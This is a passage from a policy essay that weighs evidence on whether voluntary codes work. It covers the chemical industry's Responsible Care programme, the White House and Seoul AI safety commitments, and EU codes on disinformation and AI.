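The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the leak at Bhopal had badly damaged its reputation. Members of the industry's main association had to accept a set of principles and management practices on pollution, safety and relations with local communities. For more than a decade, the association didn't require outside certification or publicly punish members that ignored the programme.

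King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, became cleaner. They used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were already dirtier than their peers. After the programme started, members improved no faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly.

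That comparison could mislead if companies joined because they expected trouble cutting their pollution, since they might then have lagged behind whether or not Responsible Care had any effect. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but shouldn't otherwise affect pollution at the plant. The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of progress.

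Membership in the safety programme may have increased pollution by reassuring regulators and neighbours enough that companies could relax. Members may also have begun to estimate their releases more honestly. Because both studies rely on what the factories reported about themselves, this would make members look worse even if they weren't polluting more.

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimating that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 per cent reduction. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. The programme seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest, which is a reason to expect the AI Code to do more to protect models from theft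 than to prevent misuse by strangers.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

Before the EU's Code existed, seven AI companies agreed with the White House in July 2023 to eight voluntary commitments, which included testing models before release, protecting model parameters from theft and marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that the July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, the text did not apply to a new model that only matched the best existing one.

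The same study scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment, and the average was just over half of the available points. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. The worst results were for protecting model parameters, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero may mean that a company disclosed nothing, not that its security was poor, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. But a promise that no outsider can check is of little use to the public, and the companies could have let an auditor confirm the basics.

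No one has cancelled these commitments, but they have lost influence. The companies intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. The administration that obtained them left office in January 2025, and no official body monitors whether companies still keep them. State laws, starting with California's, have since made parts of them binding.

The commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 were easier to check because they included a deadline. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR later compared twelve policies, including those of ten of the sixteen companies, and all ten had appeared in some form by the end of the Paris summit. By that count, just over 60 per cent of the companies met a commitment that only required them to publish a document.

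The pledge's additional effect was smaller still, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind had released its first a few days before the Seoul summit. At most seven companies therefore wrote a framework because of the pledge, and some of them might have done so anyway.

One of the seven was xAI, which published only a draft framework in time for Paris and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline too, and published the final version in August 2025, shortly after signing the safety chapter of the EU's Code. This is a single case, and xAI might have finished its framework then anyway, but the timing is what one would expect if a legal duty gets companies to act when a pledge has not.

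California's law and the EU's Code have since superseded the Seoul pledge for many of the companies that made it. IBM and Mistral, which aren't among METR's twelve, have signed the Code, so they need a framework for any model with systemic risk. Z.ai, which made the pledge as Zhipu, hasn't signed the Code, and the Future of Life Institute found no public framework from it in 2025.

### Does a law behind the code help?

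The codes not backed by law have the weakest record. Responsible Care didn't reduce pollution, and companies only partly kept their AI pledges, even where they had promised little more than a document. The fall in chemical accidents suggests these codes had some value, but companies seem to have kept the promises that suited them.

Voluntary codes worked better for a time when backed by a threat of law. Platforms opened their libraries of political ads before an election that officials were watching closely, and reviewed hate speech much faster in 2020 than in 2016. Carmakers got about two-thirds of the way to their target. But companies didn't respond to the threat consistently. Results under the hate-speech code got worse in the two years after the Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020. Perhaps the platforms saw that good behaviour could no longer prevent the law.

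Tying the disinformation code to an existing duty, the one case where the change is easy to observe, led companies to promise less. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much of what they promise they carry out. In 2022 the average service accepted about 77 measures, so fully carrying out half would mean about 38. In 2025 it accepted only 53, and would have to fully carry out about 73 per cent of them to do as much. Audits and the prospect of a fine could plausibly achieve that, but nobody has shown yet that they do.

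The AI Code leaves less room for this kind of retreat. Platforms could delete individual measures from a list of more than a hundred, whereas an AI developer signs the Code in whole or by chapter. A developer that dislikes one measure must accept it, decline the whole chapter, or get the text changed before signing. AI developers may therefore have done some of their bargaining during the Code's drafting, where outsiders could see less of it than of the platforms' bargaining in 2025.

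### Who joins

Comparing members of a code with non-members is misleading if the two groups differed from the start, and they can differ in either direction. In the chemical industry, the companies that polluted more joined, probably because they had the most to gain from a better image. Among AI developers, the more open companies joined, judging by the 2025 transparency index.

Comparing the same companies before and after they join a code helps, but companies often join when they are under unusual pressure, as the chemical industry was after Bhopal and the platforms were before the 2019 elections. They might have improved then even without a code. Changes are more convincing evidence when they match a code's specific wording and the company had no other reason to make them, as with Google's addition of manipulation to its safety framework.

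Companies that don't sign a code also limit what it can achieve. In its 2020 assessment, the Commission warned that if the large platforms policed themselves more strictly, people spreading disinformation could move to services that hadn't signed. It also reported that some non-signatory platforms had carried false claims during the pandemic. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can likewise choose one whose developer has made no commitments. Disinformation does little harm until the platform carrying it attracts an audience, but a single capable model with weak safeguards may be enough for a cyberattack.
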